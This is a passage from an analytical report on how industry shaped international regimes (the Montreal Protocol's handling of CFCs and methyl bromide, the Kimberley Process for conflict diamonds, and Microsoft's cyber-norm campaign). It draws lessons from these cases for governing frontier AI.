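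Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, doubts that DuPont agreed to the treaty in order to raise its profits. The substitutes were still imperfect in the early 1990s, and their markets were risky. Gareau, who cites Parson extensively, finds it hard to see DuPont's conduct as anything but a pursuit of profit. The largest producers gained a near-monopoly over HCFCs, and the three smallest American producers had all changed hands by 1989. These outcomes are consistent with a strategy of raising rivals' costs, but they are weak evidence of what DuPont intended three years earlier.

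In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) attributes more influence to scientists. He describes an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and pursue common policy goals. Drawing on more than thirty-five interviews and on government and UN documents, he argues that this network influenced both the US government and DuPont, which in turn changed the choices facing other governments and companies. DuPont's account is similar. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision.

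The scientific explanation fits 1988 better than 1986. In 1986, when DuPont first supported limits, scientists had not yet established that chlorine caused the ozone hole. Strong evidence came just after the Montreal meeting, with the results of research flights over Antarctica. Even in 1988, Falkner notes, the new findings did not point to a single policy, and most industries that used CFCs still defended the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise.

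Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, argues that public concern mattered much more than consensus reports. Scientists and campaigners worked through the press as well as official assessments. In the weeks before the Montreal meeting, the *New York Times* alone published eight articles on the subject, while the German press published two. This difference in coverage may help explain why the United States pressed harder for cuts than European governments did, but it is not direct evidence about DuPont.

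DuPont also had reason to fear that the United States would act alone, and the aerosol ban had shown the company how much it could lose under a purely American rule. In 1986 Steed and the director of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. They later sought a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont wanted twenty to thirty. The treaty offered slower cuts than DuPont could expect from a national law, and it also applied to foreign competitors.

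The history of DuPont's research on substitutes is the best evidence for distinguishing between these explanations. The company funded the research in the late 1970s, when the United States was restricting CFCs, and stopped in about 1981, when the new administration lost interest in further limits. It resumed in 1986, when there was still no treaty but regulation again looked likely. Its spending then rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. The National Academy of Sciences lowered estimates of ozone loss in reports from 1982 and 1983, too late to explain the decision to stop, though earlier findings may have contributed.

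Spending therefore followed the prospect of regulation fairly closely. Scientific evidence may also have persuaded DuPont, since alarm about the ozone layer and the threat of a US law both grew in 1985 and 1986. Most plausibly, the threat of a law made DuPont act in 1986, and the profit it expected from substitutes made an international limit more attractive than continued resistance. Scientific evidence made the threat credible and probably influenced the 1988 decision more directly.

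### Divisions within the industry

Falkner focuses less on DuPont's motives than on the chemical companies' power once the treaty existed. He finds that they had considerable power because they controlled the technology. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes, so they depended on the companies to tell them what was feasible and how soon. Industry experts also sat on the technical bodies that advised the parties.

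The companies had different interests, however. DuPont and Atochem invested in HCFCs and wanted to keep selling them for decades. ICI moved sooner to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. European governments came to favour earlier limits on HCFCs than the United States did. European aerosol makers had bought CFCs from the chemical companies, but they switched to hydrocarbons, which turned out to be cheaper than HCFCs, and the chemical companies lost that market.

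Electronics manufacturers had argued that they could not do without CFC-113, a cleaning solvent that was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Within a few years, many had found other cleaning methods or ways to avoid cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. This progress made it easier for governments to set tighter limits and weakened the chemical companies' lobbying against restrictions on another solvent.

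The chemical producers did better in refrigeration, where they had close ties to their customers. Greenpeace helped a nearly bankrupt East German company produce a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90% of the German household market. But the technology failed in North America, and large commercial systems everywhere continued to rely mainly on HCFCs and HFCs. The treaty's lenient phase-out dates for HCFCs reflect the influence of the producers and their refrigeration customers.

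Falkner's evidence is mostly about the years after 1987, so it does little to explain why DuPont first changed its position. It shows that the producers did not control the outcome, even though the industry was concentrated. It also suggests why they were willing to give up CFCs, which made up only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and about 0.5% of Hoechst's turnover in the late 1980s.

### Methyl bromide

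The same treaty was much less successful with methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers use to sterilise soil before planting. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40% of the world total, and half of the US amount went to Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. The environmental case for restricting it was strong, because under certain conditions each 10% cut in emissions could do as much good as bringing forward the CFC phase-out by three years.

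The parties agreed in 1992 to freeze production and consumption of methyl bromide, and in 1997 they set 2005 as the phase-out date for industrialised countries.

They also allowed exemptions for methyl bromide, on easier terms than for CFCs. A CFC exemption required a use that was "critical for health, safety or the functioning of society", while for methyl bromide a government only had to find that losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption".

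The United States used this rule to protect its growers, who feared losing sales to competitors such as China. The treaty's technical committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95% of uses, but the US government relied on economic research that the California Strawberry Commission had helped fund. In 2003 an American delegate warned that refusing the exemptions could destroy domestic support for international agreements, which Gareau interprets as a threat to leave the treaty. The parties reluctantly granted almost 10,000 tonnes for American strawberries and tomatoes in 2005, the year use should have ended. In 2007 American exemptions still exceeded 5,000 tonnes, while the European Union's came to 700. By 2009 the United States had more than 90% of the world total.

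Gareau's main explanation is that the producers of methyl bromide had no substitute to sell. They sat on the technical committee, whose co-chair, Jonathan Banks, observed that they had no business interest in alternatives. CFC producers had cooperated with similar committees once they were investing in replacements. Atochem, which belonged to both industries, became a leading producer of HCFCs, but its home state, France, opposed international restrictions on methyl bromide.

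The comparison is imperfect because the users also differed. Strawberry growers faced a direct threat to their income and had strong political support, whereas the cost of replacing CFCs was spread across many products. The US government had also protected some CFC users, as when it made its request to DuPont on behalf of car owners. Still, the treaty and its trade clause were the same, and the environmental benefit of acting was large in both cases. Gareau (2015) accepts that commercial interests influenced the early successes too, which suggests that the treaty worked best when those interests favoured a phase-out.

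### How frontier AI compares

Like the CFC industry, frontier AI is concentrated in a few companies, and governments depend on those companies for technical knowledge. The CFC case suggests that one large producer can end an industry's united opposition to regulation, especially if it expects its home government to regulate anyway.

The most important difference is that AI companies have no obvious equivalent of HCFCs. DuPont's customers wanted cold food and cool buildings, and DuPont could meet those needs with a different chemical at a higher price. A limit on the capability of AI models would restrict what customers pay for. In this respect AI companies would be closer to the makers of methyl bromide, who had nothing comparable to sell instead and whose customers feared losing business to foreign rivals.

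A safety norm could be different, because a developer that found a way to make equally capable models more reliable might profit from a rule requiring all models to meet the same standard. The method would not have to be ready when governments adopted the rule, since DuPont began commercial development of CFC substitutes in earnest only after it expected limits on CFCs. But it would have to be technically plausible, and customers would have to accept it.

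AI companies also have more to lose. DuPont could abandon CFCs without endangering the rest of its business, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier models for most of their revenue. Google and Meta have other large businesses, but both treat AI as central to their future.

The Montreal rules also relied on a product that governments could measure. Parties reported their production, imports and exports of each chemical every year, and a common scale converted tonnes into expected damage to the ozone layer. The danger of an AI model has no accepted unit like this. Some proposals for AI copy the treaty's trade clause, but customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs more easily than a government can stop people from downloading an open-weight model.

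## The Kimberley Process and the diamond industry

The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme is an agreement among governments to keep conflict diamonds, which rebel armies sell to pay for wars, out of the legal trade in rough (uncut) stones. It took effect in January 2003 and by late 2026 covered 86 countries. Governments make the decisions, but the diamond industry and campaign groups attend meetings and help inspect members, which makes the scheme a hybrid regime.

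The diamond industry, like the CFC industry, had a dominant company, the South African firm De Beers, which had controlled most of the world's supply for decades. The company's cooperation helped governments agree on the scheme within thirty months. Governments have since repeatedly failed to agree on a wider definition of a conflict diamond, even though the industry wants one.

### Diamonds and civil war

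The trade in conflict diamonds began in the early 1990s with UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola that lost its American funding when the Cold War ended. In Sierra Leone, the Revolutionary United Front traded diamonds to Charles Taylor of Liberia for weapons and training. Rebels in the Democratic Republic of Congo also sold diamonds.

Smillie (2005), in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*, explains why diamonds suited rebel armies. Many African deposits are alluvial, so the stones lie scattered over large areas. They are often only inches below the surface, and people can dig them up with simple tools. The stones are also easy to smuggle. Once a dealer has mixed diamonds from several countries, even an expert can't tell where each one came from.

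In 1998 the UN Security Council banned trade in Angolan diamonds that lacked a certificate from the Angolan government. Smugglers took UNITA's stones to other countries and exported them from there. Belgian customs records listed Gambia, which has no diamond deposits, as a source. This leakage suggested that certificates would work only if every trading country required them.

Global Witness, a London campaign group, published the first major investigation in December 1998. It accused De Beers and Belgium, among others, of trading UNITA's diamonds. In January 2000 Partnership Africa Canada, where Ian Smillie worked, published a report on diamonds and the war in Sierra Leone. UN investigators confirmed the campaigners' findings on Angola later that year.

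### Why De Beers and Antwerp were exposed

According to Bieri (2009), in *The Quest for Regulating the Global Diamond Trade*, De Beers controlled up to 80% of the market for much of the twentieth century but lost much of its share in the 1990s, as new mines opened in Russia, Australia and Canada. The company was already in decline when the campaign began but still clearly led the industry. Murdock, in *Polishing Up the Diamond Trade*, cites an industry analyst's estimate that its share was 37% in 2018, including diamonds it bought from competitors. The trade also had a bottleneck in Antwerp, Belgium, through which as much as 90% of the world's rough diamonds passed.

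De Beers depended heavily on how its customers felt about diamonds. A gem diamond has little practical use, and the company had kept prices high by holding back supply and spending hundreds of millions of dollars on advertising. In late 1999 Global Witness and three European groups began a campaign called Fatal Transactions to tell buyers about conflict diamonds. The campaigners never called for a boycott, because it would also have hurt miners in peaceful countries such as Botswana, but the possibility still worried the industry. Industry officials told Bieri they feared a repeat of the campaign against fur.

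Regulation also cost De Beers relatively little, because it had given up all its alluvial sources by 2000. Certification would probably be harder for dealers who bought from scattered diggers. This fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, although it does not prove De Beers had that aim. In July 2000 the industry created the World Diamond Council to represent mining companies, traders and jewellers in talks on conflict diamonds.

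### Thirty months of negotiation

In May 2000, South Africa's minerals minister invited governments, companies and campaign groups to Kimberley, the town where the country's diamond industry began. They agreed on the scheme in November 2002 at Interlaken, Switzerland, after a dozen meetings. Many governments had been reluctant, including the United States, Russia and China, which were hostile at first, and India and Israel, which joined the talks late. Murdock reports that the Bush administration opposed regulation because it favoured free trade, but became more willing to accept it after reports that al-Qaeda had dealt in African diamonds.

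Virginia Haufler, who co-edited the 1999 collection on private authority, attributes the speed of the agreement largely to the industry's concentration. She also points to new expectations about how companies should behave and how outsiders should respond to civil wars. In *The stuff of legends*, a study for an association of large South African companies, Noland and Spector (2006) also conclude that one firm's dominance made a quick response easier. Smillie partly agrees, writing that with De Beers willing to negotiate, the problem of uniting thousands of small family businesses "barely arose".

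The diamond industry's concentration explains its own response better than it explains the negotiation as a whole. De Beers had dominated the trade for decades without producing any rule of this kind, and the industry largely ignored conflict diamonds until the campaign threatened its sales. Governments then caused most of the delay. Negotiators had settled the main features by early 2001 and planned to finish that October, but they needed another year. According to Bieri, the industry and campaigners shared a frustration with the governments.

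In *The Power of Socialization*, Kantz gives more weight to changes in what the industry accepted as proper. She finds that the diamond industry both underwent socialisation, the process by which newcomers adopt a group's standards, and socialised others. But she argues that power made this possible, including structural power, which comes from a company's place in the economy, and discursive power, the ability to shape how people discuss an issue.

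The order of events supports Kantz's combination of the two. The threat to sales brought De Beers into the talks, and within months its officials were on first-name terms with their critics. A later episode suggests its outlook had changed at least somewhat. In October 2004, after the scheme had taken effect, Partnership Africa Canada described the poverty of alluvial diggers at a meeting. Few governments showed much interest, but over lunch De Beers proposed a joint conference, which led to a new development organisation. De Beers still had a reputation to protect, so its motives may have been mixed. Davidson (2016), in *The Lion that Didn't Roar*, draws on Bieri's interviews to show that the World Diamond Council and many governments wanted to keep this work out of the Kimberley Process.

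### From the mine to the jeweller

Suppose a dealer in Sierra Leone sells a parcel of rough diamonds to a buyer in Antwerp. Sierra Leone's government should have controls that track the stones from the mine to the export office. The parcel must travel in a tamper-resistant container with a certificate that is hard to forge. The certificate has a unique number, gives the weight and value of the stones, names the exporter and importer, and declares that the shipment complies with the scheme.

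Belgian authorities must check the certificate and confirm to Sierra Leone that the parcel has arrived. Each government also reports its trade every quarter and its production twice a year, so others can compare one country's exports with another's imports.

These rules come from the core document of the Kimberley Process (2017), which is not a treaty. No government signed it, and most of its provisions describe what participants "should" do. It has legal force because almost every serious participant passed its own laws, most of which carry fines or prison terms.

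Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. The Montreal Protocol had a similar rule, but the Kimberley ban has no exception for outsiders who follow the same standards. A country that refuses to join has almost nobody to trade rough diamonds with. Eleven governments, including the United States, sought a waiver from the World Trade Organization in case the ban broke trade rules.

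The government certificate covers only rough stones. For later sales, the industry has its own system of warranties, in which each seller gives the buyer a written statement that the diamonds comply. The core document provides for independent auditors to check companies and for the industry to set penalties. A revised version of the system, launched in 2021, covers rough and polished diamonds and jewellery, with a transition period ending on 21 September 2026 (Nkomfe, 2026, *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing*).

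A Kimberley Process certificate is a government's declaration that the stones in a parcel did not come from a conflict area, so it is only as reliable as that government's controls. Buyers can easily read too much into it. A parcel may contain stones from several countries, and Alex Yearsley of Global Witness told Reuters Events that the certificate has very little to do with country of origin.

### Review and consensus

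The 2002 agreement allowed inspections only when there were signs of serious non-compliance and the country concerned consented. Campaign groups wanted regular checks, which Israel and Australia opposed. In October 2003 participants compromised on voluntary peer review, with teams drawn from three governments, one company or industry body and one campaign group. Once several countries had volunteered, the rest found it awkward to refuse. Every member except Venezuela hosted a visit between 2004 and 2007.

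In its early years, the scheme could also punish members. The Republic of Congo exported large quantities of diamonds although it had no known mines and recorded no imports. Its implausible statistics prompted a review, and participants expelled it in 2004, though it returned in 2007.

Only participants, meaning states and the European Union, make decisions, and they do so by consensus, so each effectively has a veto. The World Diamond Council and the campaign groups are observers and have no veto, although they had negotiated as equals before Interlaken. They still have considerable influence in practice. According to Bieri, they belong to every working group except the one that selects the annual chair, and these groups do most of the Process's work.

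In 2005 Smillie defended the consensus rule, arguing that under majority voting members might have ganged up on an important country until it left. Four years later he called the peer reviews he had helped to design "a disaster" and asked for voting to replace vetoes. In Guinea, where official exports had risen by 600% in two years, a nine-member review team had spent less than two hours outside the capital. Participants had also let Venezuela remain a member after it promised to stop exporting diamonds, even though smuggling continued.

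### How much the scheme achieved

Smillie estimates that conflict diamonds made up as much as 15% of world production in the late 1990s. Production was worth about $10 billion a year, so this would be up to $1.5 billion. Bieri, citing Global Witness, gives a similar share. Ahmed bin Sulayem, who chaired the Kimberley Process for the United Arab Emirates in 2025, puts the earlier share at 4–15%. The true figure is uncertain because smugglers did not report their sales.

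The estimate for the later period comes mainly from the scheme itself. Davidson reports that the Kimberley Process used its own trade statistics to put the share of conflict diamonds below 1%. South Africa's minerals minister similarly said in 2013 that 99% of traded diamonds were conflict-free (SAnews, *Kimberly Process reforms to curb conflict diamond trade*, 2013). Official statistics are a poor guide to smuggling because they count a conflict diamond as conflict-free if it obtains a certificate.

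The trade in conflict diamonds probably still fell sharply, because the biggest diamond-funded wars ended. But the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the Kimberley Process took effect. When a government recovers a diamond field from rebels, its stones stop being conflict diamonds whether or not anyone certifies them. Noland and Spector therefore credit both the scheme and political settlements. Smillie thinks the negotiations over the scheme helped cut off the rebels' income even before it took effect, which is plausible because dealers knew investigators were watching them.

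Legal diamond exports from Sierra Leone rose from $26 million in 2001 to $126 million in 2004. The rise could have several causes, including peace, which made mining easier, and certificates, which gave traders a reason to use official channels. The expulsion of the Republic of Congo is better evidence that the scheme worked. Participants used the scheme's statistics to detect suspicious trade and its trade ban to punish the exporter.

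### Zimbabwe and Global Witness

The core document defines conflict diamonds as rough stones that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. This definition does not cover violence by the governments themselves. Andrew Bone of De Beers told Reuters Events that negotiators deliberately left out any mention of human rights over concerns about sovereignty, although he thought everyone understood that they were part of the scheme's purpose.

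The wording became a serious problem after diamonds were discovered at Marange in Zimbabwe. Campaign groups reported that the army killed about 200 miners there in October 2008. A Kimberley review team visited Zimbabwe in mid-2009 and recommended suspension, but this needed everyone's agreement, and South Africa and Russia were among the countries reluctant to act.

In June 2011, at a meeting in Kinshasa, the scheme's chair approved sales of Marange diamonds even though participants had not reached consensus. The campaign groups walked out. Most stayed in the Kimberley Process, but Global Witness, whose report had started the campaign, later left.

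Davidson argues that the mandate already covers diamonds connected to serious international crimes, including those committed by governments. The definition's explicit reference to rebels makes this reading hard to defend, and Bone's account of the negotiations also counts against it. The definition was acceptable in 2002 because it addressed concerns about sovereignty, but it left the scheme poorly equipped to deal with Zimbabwe.

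### Russia and the wider definition

In 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, another participant in the Kimberley Process. Russian diamonds make up around a third of world production, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Kimberley Process* (2025), and the EU says they help pay for the war. They remain eligible for Kimberley certificates because Russia is a state. If the scheme counted them as conflict diamonds, its estimate of the share of diamonds that fund conflict would rise from less than 1% to about a third. The UK government's *UK statement following Kimberley Process Plenary in Dubai* (2024) accuses Russia of abusing the consensus rule to prevent any discussion of the matter.

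At the next annual meeting, in Dubai in November 2025, participants considered a wider definition of conflict diamonds, supported by the World Diamond Council, that would have added violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks and private security companies. Thirty countries, including every African state present, endorsed it. JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) reports that the EU, Canada, Britain, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it left out state forces. African governments objected to mentioning state forces, saying this could infringe their sovereignty.

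Who is to blame for the failure depends on which proposal one prefers. IDEX Online's *Sunk* counts 32 dissenting countries, listing each EU member separately, but the scheme counts them as six participants. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition writes in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that "vetoes came from all sides", since states that resisted accountability for their own forces had also blocked progress. Hans Merket, a researcher and coalition member, told JCK that the EU would never have accepted a new definition while the scheme still certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free.

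Participants met again in New Delhi and finished on 4 December 2026 without agreeing on a new definition of conflict diamonds. Ronnie VanderLinden, the president of the World Diamond Council, had asked them for "a decision on two words". According to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, he will ask Ghana, the chair for 2027, to revive the talks. The scheme's administrative work continues. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026) reports that the 60 participants submitted 54 annual reports for 2025 and that the monitoring group completed six reviews.

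### The defenders' reply

bin Sulayem, in *Indispensable integrity*, argues that critics judge the scheme by a task its founders never gave it. Its purpose was to stop diamonds from financing rebellions, and he believes it has almost completely succeeded. Companies can deal with labour conditions and other abuses through their own checks on suppliers, while the certificate provides a legal minimum that no voluntary corporate pledge can match. He accepts that consensus is slow but considers this the price of getting sovereign states to take part.

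He also points to the Central African Republic, which the scheme barred from exporting diamonds for about a decade and fully readmitted in November 2024. The campaign groups, however, say the embargo encouraged smuggling and violence because it lacked strong supporting measures.

The narrow mandate is a fair defence of the scheme's early record but a less persuasive defence of its design, because the core document can change only by consensus. Although bin Sulayem describes state violence as a problem of political mandate, the voting rule makes that mandate very hard to revise. Majority voting made the Montreal Protocol's limits easier to tighten. The diamond-producing countries might never have accepted majority voting, but without it a single government can block any change to the 2002 definition of conflict diamonds.

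### What the scheme needs from its members

A hybrid regime can use companies' knowledge and campaigners' investigations, but the Kimberley Process also needs governments that can police their own territory. A smuggler can take Angolan stones into the Democratic Republic of Congo and mix them into the local supply before they reach an export office, and officials then have few ways to detect them. Strict controls in Antwerp cannot correct a false certificate issued by a country with weak controls. Governments must also let others inspect them, and by 2025 some had gone ten to fifteen years without a review visit.

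Participants in the Kimberley Process must also be willing to punish each other. Enforcement was easier when the offenders were rebel groups such as UNITA, which had no say in decisions. Zimbabwe and Russia are participants, and each can block decisions directed against it. Certification schemes proposed for AI would face this difficulty from the start if they required consensus, since the United States and China could both protect their own frontier companies.

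De Beers' decline has made the industry harder to influence through a single company. One of its main competitors, Alrosa, belongs to the Russian state, so a campaign against De Beers puts little pressure on Alrosa. But the decline probably did not cause the deadlock over the definition. De Beers and its allies could not hurry governments in 2001, when the company was stronger, and the World Diamond Council cannot overcome a veto now.

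The Kimberley Process has survived the loss of a dominant firm because its rules are in national laws and its trade ban applies to every company in a participating country. A norm for frontier AI that relied on pledges from today's leading companies would lack this protection if new companies overtook them.

AI companies may also be less exposed to consumer pressure than De Beers was. A couple can choose another stone for an engagement ring, and laboratory-grown diamonds have made this easier. In May 2018 a one-carat mined diamond cost about $6,000 and a similar laboratory-grown one about $4,200, and De Beers announced that it would sell its own laboratory-grown version for $800. A business that relies on an AI model for its daily work would find the model harder to give up, although it could switch to a competitor that offered a similar one.

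## Microsoft's campaign for rules on state cyberattacks

In February 2017 Microsoft asked the world's governments to adopt a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty to stop states from attacking civilians and companies over the internet. Unlike DuPont and the diamond industry, which had spent years resisting or ignoring rules that others wanted for them, Microsoft started its own campaign, aimed mainly at changing the conduct of states. In 2018 it led a group of technology companies that signed a pledge, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. It also worked closely with the French government on the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration open to states, companies and campaign groups. This is separate from the Paris Call of November 2026 on AI.

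The campaign attracted more than a thousand supporters, but several of the states most active in cyberattacks did not join. It is much harder to show that the campaign changed the behavior of any government or company.

### The Digital Geneva Convention

Governments had been discussing the subject at the United Nations for almost twenty years. In 1998 Russia proposed a ban on information weapons. Western states did not want a binding treaty, so the General Assembly set up expert groups, which began meeting in 2004. Three of the first four agreed on non-binding reports. In July 2015 experts from twenty countries recommended, among other things, that states not damage each other's critical infrastructure. That September the United States and China promised not to steal companies' intellectual property by hacking, and the G20 endorsed the same principle two months later.

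In *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for turning these norms into binding rules. He argued that private companies own and run most of the internet, from undersea cables to data centres, so a company usually has to respond first when a government attacks through it. The original Geneva Conventions protect civilians in wartime, he wrote, but governments were now attacking civilians in peacetime.

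Under the proposed treaty, states would not attack the private sector or critical infrastructure, or hack to steal intellectual property. They would help companies detect and recover from attacks. A government that found a software flaw would have to report it to the software's maker rather than stockpile, sell or exploit it. An independent organisation of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would investigate major attacks and publish its evidence about which state was responsible. Smith compared this organisation to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The new organisation's power would come from publicity, since the proposal included no other penalty.

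Smith asked technology companies to act as a neutral "Digital Switzerland" that would defend customers everywhere and help attack none of them. The companies would also give security updates to all users and coordinate how they disclosed flaws. They would make these promises voluntarily, whereas states would accept new law. Smith said companies already refused to help with attacks, so by his account they would give up little by promising not to.

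Governments showed little enthusiasm for a new convention. The UN expert group that met in 2016 and 2017 failed to agree on a report. Hurel and Lobato write in *Unpacking Cyber Norms* that officials pointed to the many existing initiatives and struggled to see what a convention would add. By November 2018 Smith was calling the convention a "long-term aspiration".

### The Tech Accord

Microsoft had published papers on cyber norms before 2017. According to War on the Rocks, some officials asked why its 2015 paper dealt only with states. When Microsoft added norms for companies in 2016, critics asked why no other company had joined it. The Tech Accord was partly an answer to both complaints.

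Thirty-four companies, including Cisco, Facebook, Nokia and Oracle, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord on 17 April 2018. They promised to protect all customers whatever the motive for an attack, to help users and developers defend themselves, and to work together on threats and software flaws. Most of this was already common in the security industry. The promise that attracted the most attention, according to SiliconANGLE (2018), was that they would not help governments launch cyberattacks against "innocent citizens and enterprises".

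That wording leaves a large gap, because it does not bar a company from helping one state attack another state's armed forces or intelligence services. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Building a Voice for Peace and Security Online* (2023) describes the commitment much more broadly, as one not to take part in offensive cyber operations. In 2026 the group's website summarised the same principle as "not knowingly undermining the security of the online environment". A company that helped its own country's army disable an enemy's network would break the 2023 version of the promise but not the original. Whether it would also break the 2026 version depends on what counts as the online environment.

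The accord also does not cover legal demands for data. A government may not need to hack anything to get a customer's emails if it can order the company to hand them over, and many technology companies comply with such orders.

Apple, Amazon and Google had not signed the accord by June 2018, according to Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*. Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez analysed the accord's 110 members as of July 2019 and found that Google was still missing and that no company from China, Russia or Israel had joined. Sixty-three members were American and thirty-nine European. The largest group, thirty-eight companies, sold information security, so defending customers, as the accord pledged, was already their business. The accord later grew to 162 signatories.

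### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call on 12 November 2018. Its nine principles apply to both states and companies. As Professional Security reported, supporters agreed to work together to protect elections and the basic functioning of the internet, combat theft of intellectual property, limit the spread of malicious software and make digital products more secure. They also agreed to act against online mercenaries and offensive action by non-state actors, including counterattacks by companies.

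Governments found this much easier to accept than Smith's treaty. It was not binding, it created no body to investigate them, and it mostly committed them to cooperate against threats, with much less about limiting their own conduct.

The first supporters of the Paris Call included more than 50 states, 90 campaign groups and universities, and 130 companies and business groups, according to the Council of Europe's *Paris Call on Cyberspace*. Google endorsed the call, although it had not signed the Tech Accord. EM360Tech lists the United States, Australia, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Israel and Saudi Arabia among the states that did not join at first. The United States and the European Union joined later, according to the Paris Peace Forum, which puts the total at 1,200 supporters.

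The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* gives a later count of 79 states. That is about 41% of the UN's members, well past Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, but the states whose support matters most are those that carry out cyberattacks. The American decision to join therefore mattered more than dozens of other signatures, and the absence of China and Russia at the launch was a serious weakness despite the number of signatories. The paper also recommends concrete goals for each of the Paris Call's working groups, which implies that the groups needed clearer ones.

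### Why companies promote norms

The most systematic research on companies as norm entrepreneurs is a German project by Annegret Flohr and three colleagues, two of whom summarise it in *Vom Business Case zum Public Case?* (Wolf and Schwindenhammer 2011). The project examined 256 companies that had helped to set or develop norms in six voluntary schemes on subjects such as bribery, labour conditions and money laundering. Only ten companies, including Shell, Deutsche Bank and Tata, had done so in at least three schemes.

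All ten operated under widely differing national rules, so they had reason to want a single standard, which would reduce the cost of adapting to each country. They faced some attention from international campaign groups, which gave them reason to protect their public acceptance. The schemes they joined also had to be flexible.

From there, Wolf and Schwindenhammer describe two routes. On the first, a company acts because its reputation is vulnerable, often because it sells a well-known brand to consumers, and it prefers schemes that leave it free to run its own affairs. On the second, it acts because it has learned from its home country or its own culture to share responsibility for public goods. The two routes can reinforce each other. Since the project derived these conditions from the ten most active companies, they explain why a company became a norm entrepreneur better than they predict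 which company will be next.

Microsoft was not among the ten, but it fits the first route well. It sold products almost everywhere, and in 2018 Windows ran on more than 80% of desktop computers. Gorwa and Peez argue that it also had a reputation to repair. In 2007 it became the first company in PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained data on foreign users, and Edward Snowden's leaks made this public in 2013. Microsoft then called for limits on surveillance, and by the end of that year Smith was comparing government snooping to malware.

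On this account, Microsoft had accepted a higher standard and wanted its competitors to accept it too. Smith said in 2018 that the Tech Accord would help to "create a floor" and prevent a race to the bottom. This resembles the strategy of raising rivals' costs, but lost trust is a more convincing motive, because a promise not to help with attacks costs most software companies very little. A Microsoft representative interviewed in 2019 recalled that some Latin American governments, which were also customers, had been suspicious of the company, partly because it answered to US law.

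Reputation also explains the smaller members' behaviour fairly well. Several issued statements that presented them as industry leaders alongside Microsoft and Facebook. But only 40 of the 110 members published any statement about joining, and Facebook, Cisco and Oracle did not. Gorwa and Peez see this as a reason to doubt that the accord was purely an exercise in public relations.

Hurel and Lobato focus on whose conduct Microsoft wanted to change. Companies that promote norms usually start with their own behaviour and then try to persuade their competitors to follow, while campaign groups try to change governments. Microsoft tried to change the conduct of both companies and governments. It set up a diplomacy team, wrote policy papers for governments and attended the meetings where diplomats discussed cyber norms. Hurel and Lobato call the company a "quasi-diplomatic" actor and think it may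 have set a precedent for other companies, whether or not states accept its proposals.

### Expertise or distraction

Microsoft's supporters can point to knowledge and legal tools that many governments lacked. In 2016 Microsoft traced an attack to a group linked to a foreign state, which had registered web addresses using Microsoft's trademarks. The company went to a US court and then took over sixty of the addresses, in forty-nine countries, which cut the hackers off from the computers they had infected. Microsoft could also bring different groups together. Governments, companies and campaign groups all supported the Paris Call, a year after the UN's experts had failed to agree on a text, and Microsoft was sometimes the only company present at closed meetings on cyber norms.

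Critics reply that Microsoft drew attention to what states do and away from its own products. Hurel and Lobato note that some sceptics saw the industry's reliance on insecure software as a source of the danger. If an intelligence agency finds a flaw in Windows and keeps it secret, and criminals later find it and use it to shut down a hospital, the agency is at fault for its silence, but Microsoft wrote the flawed code. Smith's treaty would have required the agency to report the flaw. His proposals for companies covered repairing software after somebody found a problem, but did not include a minimum security standard before sale or compensation for customers.

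This criticism fits the 2017 proposal better than what followed. The Tech Accord commits its members to designing products that put security first, and the Paris Call includes a similar principle. But neither sets a standard that an outsider could check. The Tech Accord's members promised to report publicly on their progress, but by 2019 the accord had no independent assessments and no procedure for complaints. The Global Network Initiative, an older scheme on privacy and censorship that includes campaign groups, has outsiders assess its member companies every two years.

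Both readings are probably right about part of the campaign. A company can know more than governments about cyberattacks and still prefer rules that mostly restrict governments. The stronger objection to the Tech Accord is its lack of outside scrutiny. Wolf and Schwindenhammer argue that private rules need to respond to public concerns, give affected people a say and hold the rule-makers to account. The accord does poorly on the last two because it has no campaign groups as members and nobody checks whether the companies comply.

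### What changed

Few of the ideas that appear in both Microsoft's proposals and UN texts can be credited to Microsoft. The UN experts had recommended protecting critical infrastructure in 2015, and Smith's proposal cited their report. Microsoft had published its own principles in 2013 and may have influenced the experts, but publishing first does not show that it did. By 2020, two UN groups, several expert commissions and industry coalitions, and the Paris Call were all promoting cyber norms (Carnegie Endowment, 2020), so even a later UN text that closely matched one of Microsoft's proposals could have come from many sources. The Paris Call left out Smith's most distinctive idea, an international body to name attackers.

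The Tech Accord's members have mostly issued guidance and joint statements and cooperated on technical matters. In August 2018, for example, they endorsed an existing set of rules for routing internet traffic more securely. This work may well have been useful, but it does not show whether they have kept their promise about attacks. If a government asked a member for help with an attack, both the request and the member's answer would probably be secret.

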